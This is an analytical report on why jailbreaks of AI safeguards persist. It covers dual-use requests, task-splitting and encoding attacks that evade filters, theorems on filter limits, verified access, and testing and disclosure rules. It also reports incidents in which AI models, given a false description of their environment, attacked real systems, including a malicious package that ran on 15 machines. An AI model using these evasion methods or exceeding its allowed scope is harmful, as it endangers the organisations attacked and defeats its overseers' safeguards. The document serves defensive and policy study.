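### Small budgets, unlimited tries and full access

Leading AI companies can spend far more than the academics who built many of these defences, so a company wouldn't necessarily fail where a university team did. But some of the 12 defences came from companies, and one of these, Google's Model Armor, did no better than the other detectors. In image classification, Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast suggests that a much larger budget wouldn't be enough without new methods. Still, most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested were small models, so their failure is weak evidence about Anthropic's classifiers, which have withstood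 far more red-teaming.

The attackers had advantages too. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how much work it would take. The automated attacks on detectors could use the detector's confidence score, while a customer of a commercial chatbot usually sees only whether the system answered. In the Go experiments, the adversary could query the defended program for its response to any position.

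Attackers' access doesn't explain all the failures. MELON's success depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works, but automated attacks still beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge. The human participants also had only limited information about the systems they were attacking. But there were more than 500 of them, and a defence that one of them can break might still stop most people working alone.

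The image tests also use a different standard for success. The attacker can alter each picture differently, and every wrong label counts as a failure of the classifier. This is more like finding a separate narrow jailbreak for each question than one universal jailbreak. So the fact that a quarter of pictures fool the best classifier doesn't imply that a quarter of weapons questions would get past a good safeguard. Although Gleave helped show how fragile Go programs were, he has grown more optimistic about defending against jailbreaks, which is consistent with this difference.

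Monitoring and account bans are probably the biggest difference between these experiments and a commercial product. The automated attacks all improve through many failed attempts, which monitoring could detect. An attacker could practise on a different model instead, and Tsipras and colleagues explain why altered pictures that fool one classifier often fool another. But this approach worked badly in Go, where the adversary that beat the original KataGo in 97% of games won only 2.5% against the vision transformer until the researchers trained it against that program. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a company can make attacks much harder by limiting how long anyone can practise on its model, though cheap replacement accounts would weaken that protection.

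## Requests whose purpose the text does not show

Some requests would be hard to handle even if nobody could fool a classifier. A security consultant and a criminal might both ask a model for a program that exploits a certain flaw in a mail server. Only the consultant has the owner's permission, but a safeguard can't determine that from the request, even if it interprets the text correctly.

### One hundred identical requests

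Suppose 95 defenders and five attackers send a model the same request, word for word. The developer can allow the request, which helps both groups, or block it, which stops the attackers but also turns away the defenders.

A classifier that sees only the text has to give all 100 requests the same score. Better training might move that score from 0.3 to 0.05, which would match the true share of attackers, but any threshold would let through either all 100 requests or none. Blocking half of them at random would stop 2.5 attackers and turn away 47.5 defenders on average. That is 19 defenders for every attacker, the same ratio as blocking all the requests, and the blocked attackers could ask again.

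When the text of a request doesn't show its purpose, the trade-off and limit explanations describe the same situation. The developer chose to let attackers through because it couldn't stop them without also refusing defenders. Spending more on text classifiers wouldn't change this.

The right choice depends on the harm. If each answer to a defender is worth one unit and each answer to an attacker does h units of damage, allowing the request does more good than harm when

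95 > 5h

or when h is below 19. A list of a company's public web servers probably falls below that figure. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw in hospital software probably doesn't.

Real requests are seldom identical, and careless attackers sometimes reveal what they want. A classifier can use these clues, but an attacker who learns what the clues are can leave them out.

### Anthropic's four categories

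Anthropic gives these examples for the four categories of cybersecurity request that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, bug bounties, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
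| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Anthropic sorts activities mainly by how useful they usually are to attackers compared with defenders. It says defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including ways of avoiding detection, but it blocks those techniques anyway because they can do so much harm. In effect, the company has estimated h for a whole class of requests and decided it is too high.

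Purpose matters most in the high-risk category, where Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can state both in the prompt, but a classifier can't verify either from the text.

The rule on finding flaws does not depend on the requester's purpose. If several widely available models can find a flaw, an attacker gains little by asking Fable 5, while the code's owner gains a chance to fix it. But a request to look for flaws in code reads the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or one only a top expert would notice. An output classifier could apply the rule more easily because the answer describes the flaw, but it would still have to judge whether other models could have found that flaw.

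Safeguards can also block defenders from doing work that Anthropic lists as benign, such as log analysis and incident response. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. A better classifier might have recognised that the team was investigating an attack, so this failure was probably more avoidable than the one in the invented example.

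### Venom, vaccines and rare attackers

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone looking for a poison could ask about the same components. A vaccine researcher's questions about growing a pathogen may also match an attacker's.

Attackers are presumably much rarer among biologists than the five in 100 above. If only one in a million were an attacker, blocking a request would turn away 999,999 honest people for each attacker stopped. Blocking could still be the better choice if the attacker might start an epidemic, which is roughly how Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

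Some attackers may also have real scientific credentials. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such a programme already write like researchers, so they wouldn't need to imitate the style.

### The Hacktron break-in

Legitimate hacking can closely resemble a crime. On 25 July 2026, for example, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to the company's internal code. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they used one of the accounts to propose a change to that code so that they could prove their access without reading anything sensitive.

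Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* describes the work as an authorised security assessment and reports that OpenAI paid the team $6,500. Claude did much of the technical work. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled over several sessions to write a working exploit. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which produced one within a few hours. The researchers estimated that they spent a few hours in total on the work themselves.

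They developed the exploit on a private copy of the forum software that OpenAI used, then used it on OpenAI's real forum. Careful researchers test exploits on private copies, as a careful criminal would. A model asked to help with such a test cannot reliably check whether the system is a private copy or where the user will use the exploit afterwards.

Models have attacked real organisations after receiving a false description of the target. Financial Express reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such cases among 141,006 test runs. The instructions told Claude models that they were in a hacking exercise with no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environments connected. The models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise, and one created a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The false description was accidental in these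 cases, but a criminal could supply one on purpose.

TechRadar cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Hacktron team used a "special version" of Claude for "qualified cybersecurity practitioners". If so, Anthropic had deliberately given such practitioners more freedom than ordinary customers, and the break-in is partly a success for that policy, since it led to repairs. It also shows how useful such access would be to a criminal. The team's wider research, which covered Slack, Zoom and Meta among others, took two months and cost less than $3,000 in model use. As far as the team knows, Shopify was the only company that noticed.

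### Harmful tasks in permitted parts

A user can also hide a purpose by asking for a harmful thing one harmless part at a time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write this as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where w is a forbidden text, each e is a permitted part, and S is the way the parts fit together. Their example is ransomware, because its individual functions can be harmless. If the user requests each function in a separate conversation, a filter that judges one conversation at a time never sees anything forbidden. Many honest programmers ask for the same functions, so blocking them would cause the same over-refusal as in the invented example.

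The argument depends on the attacker knowing which parts to ask for and how to combine them. In the extreme case, the parts are single letters. Every useful model must be allowed to write those, but anyone who can arrange them into instructions already has the instructions. Splitting a task therefore helps an expert who wants to save time more than a novice who doesn't know what a weapon requires. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user might be able to learn from the model itself how to split the task and combine the parts.

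The paper also contains two impossibility results. One applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, but point out that antivirus software on real computers still has great difficulty recognising malicious programs. The theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but a filter that misses some programs can still stop most attackers.

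The other result applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that

1. the model can convert its answer into any code the user specifies,
2. the user may know how to decode the result, and
3. the filter sees only the answer.

Any permitted answer could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must never let a forbidden answer through has to block everything. Developers don't demand such certainty in practice, and they can give a filter more information. Glukhov and colleagues say this strict result wouldn't cover a filter that reads requests and answers together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also left out methods that use the model's internal signals, such as Anthropic's probe. Splitting a task into parts could still get past a filter that reads both sides of one conversation.

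A monitor that reads a month of an account's conversations may detect a harmful task split across several requests. An attacker could spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Even a complete history might be ambiguous, since Hacktron's would presumably have looked much like a criminal's. Glukhov and colleagues still want developers to treat misuse as a security problem and adopt the access controls and user monitoring that other computer systems use.

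### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, which depends on how much computation a filter can use. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a long computation. Suppose a model has a minute to process a request, its filter has a second, and a puzzle takes 30 seconds to open. The model could read a harmful instruction locked inside, but the filter couldn't distinguish the puzzle from harmless text.

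The theorem is roughly that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings once the system is in use.

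The theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million. This history is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT has such a weakness or how long an attacker would need to exploit it.

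Two further theorems cover filters that may run for longer, even longer than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. It does so through either a shared secret or a public key, which lets anyone write a message that only the model can read. These results matter more for a deliberately sabotaged model than for an ordinary commercial one.

Output checks don't fully solve the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the proof uses a definition of harm chosen to make harm hard to recognise, and their example is a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They also say an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Detailed instructions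 for making a nerve agent are much closer to that case, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an output classifier to miss them.

The theorems also don't fully cover Anthropic's newest design, because Ball and colleagues conclude only that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, and this design's probe reads the guarded model's internal activity. The proofs don't cover account bans either. A developer that discovers the harm later can close the account, even if no filter could have recognised the original prompt.

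The text of a request for an exploit doesn't show whether the person asking has the server owner's permission. More computing power would let a filter solve a time-lock puzzle, but it wouldn't supply this missing fact. For dual-use requests, developers have to get that information from somewhere other than the text.

### Checking the person instead of the text

Verified access means that a developer checks who a user is and then relaxes some safeguards for that user. In the invented example, suppose 80 of the 95 defenders pass the check and one of the five attackers gets in with a stolen account. If helping an attacker does 30 units of harm, the outcomes are:

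| Rule | Defenders helped | Attackers helped | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everyone | 95 | 5 | 95 − 150 = −55 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow verified users only | 80 | 1 | 80 − 30 = 50 |

Imperfect verification still does better than either rule based on the text. If each attacker did 100 units of harm instead, the last row would come to −20 and blocking everyone would again be best. The more dangerous the request, the fewer attackers the check can admit and still do better than blocking everyone.

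Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. This could help the researchers for whom Fable 5 remained unsuitable after its August update. In cybersecurity, Anthropic similarly offers vetted access to Mythos and the version for practitioners that the Hacktron team reportedly used.

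OpenAI takes a similar approach. After its models attacked Hugging Face, it added the company to a "trusted access" programme so that Hugging Face's staff could use OpenAI's models to improve their security, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). OpenAI also plans to offer less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

Stolen accounts are a weakness of such programmes. Hacktron's researchers took over accounts belonging to employees of a leading AI company. A criminal who took over a verified user's account would get that user's looser safeguards, and the requests would appear to come from someone the developer already trusted. Stronger login checks would make this harder, and monitoring might detect an abrupt change in the user's requests.

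Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. A verified biologist may want to hurt people, and a verified security tester may attack a company that never hired them. Checking a person's profession doesn't establish the purpose of each request, but the developer then knows whom to report, which should deter some people. A developer could also ask for proof that a system's owner has agreed to a test, though this would be slow and wouldn't suit researchers who look for flaws in widely used software.

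The third drawback is that programmes for professionals are most likely to exclude students, independent researchers and small organisations that can't easily document what they do. Even Hugging Face, a well-known company, joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack. Nationality can matter too. The Hacktron researchers were in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), so the US export order in June would have barred them from Fable 5 however good their credentials. A developer can widen access by accepting weaker evidence of identity, but attackers can fake such evidence more easily.

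## Evidence that would separate choice from difficulty

Each of the cases so far fits more than one explanation, usually because testers measured how hard a model was to jailbreak but not over-refusal, or because a developer changed several things at once. Six tests could better distinguish the explanations, and outsiders could run some of them without help from developers.

### Comparing subjects and developers

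Researchers could compare one model's defences across several subjects. If the developer has neglected a weak subject, applying the defences it uses elsewhere should make that subject much harder to jailbreak while blocking hardly any more harmless requests. If hardening the subject means blocking many more harmless users, the weakness reflects a trade-off with helpfulness. If jailbreaks take too little effort even on the subject the developer has worked hardest to defend, that suggests an inability to defend against them.

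The UK AI Security Institute took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biology and ten minutes on other harms, which suggests that developers could defend the weak subjects better. The main confounder is that harmful requests are easier to tell apart from harmless ones in biology, where developers also worked hardest. Researchers could control for this by comparing two subjects in which a basic classifier separates harmful from harmless requests equally well, so that only the developer's effort differs. Finding the weak subjects takes little effort. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues found that random search and an expert's combinations gave almost the same ranking of model and subject pairings (rank correlation 0.93).

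Comparing several developers' models on one subject requires measuring how much effort each model takes to jailbreak and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). If one model is much easier to jailbreak than a rival model with the same over-refusal rate, that suggests its developer under-invested in defense. If more robust models also over-refuse more, that suggests a trade-off. If even the best model falls short, that suggests a limit on developers' ability to defend. FORTRESS measured over-refusal but used fixed prompts, which don't show how much effort a jailbreak takes, while FAR.AI estimated that effort but not over-refusal. Together they show a wide gap between developers, but not how much of it comes from the more robust models refusing more.

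The main confounder is ability, because a model that knows little chemistry can look safe. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 FAR.AI study, reports an attempt to measure chemistry knowledge and compliance separately. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Chemistry knowledge can't explain that difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, but it got only about 45% of the chemistry questions right, so it had less knowledge for its safeguards to block.

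### Following one developer over time

A sudden rise in the stakes gives a developer a strong reason to defend its model as well as it can. If it had been under-investing, its safeguards should improve quickly with known methods, and harmless users should notice little change. If it had been trading some safety for helpfulness, it should improve its safeguards by blocking more requests, including harmless ones. If it had already reached the limit of its ability to defend the model, outside experts should still be able to break it about as easily as before.

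Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 looks like a trade-off, because it increased false positives. Time is the main confounder. Three weeks is enough to train a new classifier but not to develop a method that takes a year, so a developer that neglected such a method earlier may seem to have reached a limit. Testers would have to measure how difficult attacks are just before the event, just after it and again a year later.

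A slower test is to hold over-refusal fixed while a developer keeps investing in defenses. Large early gains from known methods suggest that the developer had under-invested. If the gains stop and attacks get harder again only when the developer allows more over-refusal, the remaining jailbreaks reflect a trade-off. If more over-refusal doesn't help either, the developer has reached the limit of its methods. Results over time from Anthropic's classifiers come closest to this test. Refusals stayed below 0.1% of traffic, and the hours needed to find a serious vulnerability didn't rise steadily.

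However, attackers also improve, so a defence can get stronger without taking longer to break. Suppose experts in 2025 needed 30 hours to break that year's version of a system, and experts in 2026 need 30 hours to break the new one. If the 2026 experts can break the 2025 version in five hours, without having seen earlier jailbreaks of it, then the new version takes the same people six times as long to break. Testers should therefore give every new team the old versions as well.

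### Systems with nothing to refuse

If developers leave jailbreaks in place mainly to avoid over-refusal, defences should hold up much better in systems that have no requests to refuse. Image classifiers and Go programs are such systems, and attackers could still defeat them, even where researchers accepted worse ordinary performance. This favours an inability to defend, at least with the methods those researchers tried. If failures disappear once someone spends more on known methods, that would favour under-investment over an inability to defend, and if they persist, the reverse.

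The main confounders are that these systems differ from a chatbot in many other ways and that researchers often gave the attackers unlimited practice. A chatbot that guards a random password would be a closer comparison. No honest user needs the password, so the developer could block every attempt to get it without refusing anyone with a good reason to ask. Attackers could use much the same methods as against a safeguard for weapons questions.

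### Sweeping the classifier's threshold

The most direct test varies only the threshold for blocking a conversation. A developer would take one finished system and choose three thresholds, at which it wrongly blocks 0.05%, 0.5% and 5% of harmless conversations. Different red teams of equal skill would attack each setting, because a team that had broken one setting would carry its method over to the next. The teams could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and the testers would record how many expert hours each team needed to find a universal jailbreak.

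These results for two systems are invented:

| Over-refusal rate | Expert hours to a universal jailbreak, system A | Expert hours to a universal jailbreak, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 55 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 60 |

In system A, attacks take ten times as long when the over-refusal rate is ten times as high. A developer that runs it at 0.05% could have raised the attack time to 400 hours by blocking 0.5% of harmless conversations. It chose not to, so its remaining jailbreaks reflect a trade-off.

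In system B, raising over-refusal a hundredfold delays an expert by only 20 more hours. On a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day, the developer would wrongly block 495,000 more of them each day. If the harm calls for much more than 60 hours of protection, this indicates a limit of the method.

System B's pattern would arise if some disguises made a nerve-agent request score lower than most recipes, and system A's pattern would arise if most disguises lowered the score only part of the way to that level.

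Neither set of results shows what a better method could do, because moving the threshold doesn't change the classifier's scores, while retraining it or adding a probe does. For example, sweeping the threshold of Anthropic's early prototype would not have revealed that retraining could remove most of its refusals. Suppose a competitor already has a system that takes 5,000 hours to break at 0.05%, and has published how it works. The developers of A and B would then both be under-investing, despite their very different results. To detect this, testers have to compare the sweeps of different systems.

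The sweep would take less work than the figure of 4,000 hours suggests. To tell A from B, three teams could each spend 100 hours on the strictest setting. If every hour brings the same chance of success, the chance that all three teams fail is about 93% against A and less than 1% against B. These percentages are rough because real attackers learn as they go. It would take many more teams to confirm that B's small rise from 40 to 60 hours is real.

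Marking is the main confounder, because an adaptive attacker produces a lot of answers and each is another chance for the grader to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give the probability of at least one false success as

1 − (1 − f)^K

where f is the share of failed attempts that the grader wrongly marks as successes, K is the number of failed attempts, and the mistakes are independent. With f at 2.3%, the rate for FAR.AI's grader, 100 failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 90% of the time. Requiring success on several questions makes a false universal jailbreak much less likely, and human experts could check the rest.

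Published work covers only parts of the threshold sweep. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detectors at thresholds set for 5% and 1% false positives. It also examines whether a threshold chosen on a clean set of harmless prompts still gives the intended false-positive rate on more realistic traffic. But it uses only published jailbreaks, with no attackers adapting to the detector. Anthropic's 2025 tests included adaptive attackers, but the systems tested differed in more than their thresholds.

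### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can't run most of these tests without figures that only developers have, such as how many staff and how much computing power they put into safeguards each year. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards, but that could mean adding ten people or 200.

To show that the remaining jailbreaks are a choice, developers would have to say which mitigations they rejected and why. A company that rejected a filter because it blocked 3% of harmless coding requests in testing made a trade-off, while one that never tested the filter may just have neglected the problem. Developers would also have to report the filter thresholds they considered and how much effort an attack took at each.

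Anthropic has already published some of this evidence in its paper on the newer classifiers, which compares refusal rates and vulnerabilities for four designs. Releasing such figures doesn't seem to have helped attackers much. Publishing a list of known weaknesses that a developer decided not to fix would be riskier, but the developer could show it to a government tester or an auditor instead.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for reporting test results both with and without safeguards, to show what the safeguards contribute. At the time, OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had reported only the capabilities of low-refusal versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google had reported only how Gemini 1.5 behaved with safeguards on. Companies now test more, but Gray Swan (2026), the security company behind the public tracker, says much of their evaluation data remains private.

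### What the rules require now

Developers have voluntarily included some of this evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its card for Fable 5, for example, Anthropic explained that it had put robustness ahead of precision to launch sooner.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the approach behind the law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims.

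New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release each new frontier model. Large developers' frameworks must also cover mitigations, deployment decisions and outside evaluation. A developer could presumably meet the mitigation requirement by describing only the mitigations it uses, not those it rejected. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

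Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes that federal measures are still voluntary and that bills to make audits mandatory haven't passed. Auditors check whether a company complies with the law, so they would report attack costs only if the law or the company's own framework required it. None of the duties described in these accounts requires companies to publish safeguard budgets, rejected mitigations or attack costs at several thresholds.

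The European Union comes closer to a rule against under-investment. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. They also recognise that it is important to keep assessing whether their mitigations work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they must go through a risk-management process before every major deployment decision. A developer that lacks defences its competitors already use would struggle to claim that it meets the state-of-the-art standard, but that standard doesn't settle how much over-refusal a developer should accept.

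Written frameworks can be inadequate. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the European chapter, but warned that it didn't consider the sample state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

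On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state standards and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the recommendations become law, the state could require a threshold sweep as part of that testing.

### Weighing what developers say

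Outsiders currently rely heavily on developers' own explanations for why jailbreaks remain, and a developer can benefit from either explanation. Calling them a chosen trade-off makes a company look in control and implies that it could tighten its safeguards whenever a government asked, while calling them impossible to prevent lowers the standard that customers, courts and regulators expect.

In a July 2026 post, Anthropic made statements pointing to both choice and difficulty. It wrote that it can adjust Fable 5's safety margin to be more confident of catching harmful requests, but also that some jailbreaks might exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". These statements are compatible because different jailbreaks can have different causes, but quoting only one would be misleading.

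A statement is more credible when it harms the company that makes it. Anthropic gained little by admitting that it had made the "wrong tradeoff" with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But it had a lot to gain from arguing that no company could meet the government's standard while its own best model was under a government ban. That argument may be correct, but outsiders need evidence beyond Anthropic's own statements.

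A developer making either claim should also have records to support it. One that chose its level of robustness should be able to estimate how much effort an attack would take at a stricter setting. One that calls better protection impossible should be able to list the defences it tried and say how quickly red-teamers broke them. A developer that can produce neither probably never looked into the question, which would suggest under-investment. Records from the time of the decision are stronger evidence than explanations written after an incident. Employees may also contradict their company's account, and SB 53 gives whistleblowers some protection.

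Outside testers have interests too. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's press release, calls the failures it found "preventable with engineering that exists today", a claim that also promotes the standard FAR.AI wrote. Gray Swan runs private evaluations for AI companies, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Both groups publish results that others can examine, so their claims are easier to check than a developer's account of its own decisions.

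### Two scales for severity

To compare how much effort different jailbreaks take, testers need to agree on how serious each one is, because an hour spent getting a model to write a rude joke isn't comparable with an hour spent getting a working exploit. Security teams rate software flaws on a common scale, CVSS, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines what two decades of experience with it could teach people who rate jailbreaks.

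There are now two proposals for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic published its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) draft in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released its Jailbreak Rating Framework that November.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework |
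|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak gives an attacker | Capability gain, breadth of capability gain | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily someone can use it | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Scoring | The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Each axis scores 0 to 3; severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical |
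| Status | Early draft, open to comments | Version 1.0, open to comments until 21 December 2026 |

Capability gain matters most on both scales. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, Anthropic rates it CJS-0 and scores it no further. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors might raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak works in combination with others or nobody can fix it soon.

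Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains how the Forum defines its scores. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if the model can then attack about as well as it could without safeguards. It gets 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack. For ease of deployment, it gets 0 if an expert has to steer it and 3 if it lets a novice run an automated attack. It gets 3 for ease of discovery if anyone can look it up. Kumari reported in *Explained* on 9 November that the Forum advises against relying on the framework while the Forum collects comments, and plans to test it on different jailbreaks.

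### Why a count isn't enough

Suppose red-teamers find 100 CJS-1 jailbreaks in model X and one CJS-4 jailbreak in model Y, and each level is five times as serious as the last. X looks far worse by count, but Y's jailbreak is 125 times as serious as any of X's.

The counts, 100 for X and one for Y, also don't show why the jailbreaks remain. X's developer may have left its 100 in place because blocking them would have turned away programmers, or because it never tried to block them. Y's developer may have spent a year failing to stop the one that matters.

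FAR.AI's press release gives totals of 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts are more informative than most because they include only universal jailbreaks. But many may be variations on the same few ideas, so fixing Grok wouldn't necessarily take more work than fixing Gemini. Counts of reported jailbreaks are even harder to interpret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies what they find, so a model may have few reported jailbreaks because few people report them.

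The severity scales have three limitations when used in the six tests. They cover only cybersecurity, so they can't compare a biology jailbreak with a hacking jailbreak. Their baseline also changes over time, as it did for Log4Shell, so testers should record which tools they compared a jailbreak with and when. Finally, the discoverability score partly measures attack effort, since a jailbreak that takes months to find scores low on it. Testers who want to know how much harm an attacker can do per hour of effort should therefore use the scores for capability gain and breadth, and measure the hours separately.

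People can still disagree about the scores. According to Anthropic, other models could do everything that the Amazon bypass unlocked in Fable 5, so the bypass would presumably score CJS-0 on the company's draft scale. An official who suspected that the same technique would also work on harder targets could rate it much higher. To settle the disagreement, someone other than Anthropic would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can exploit.
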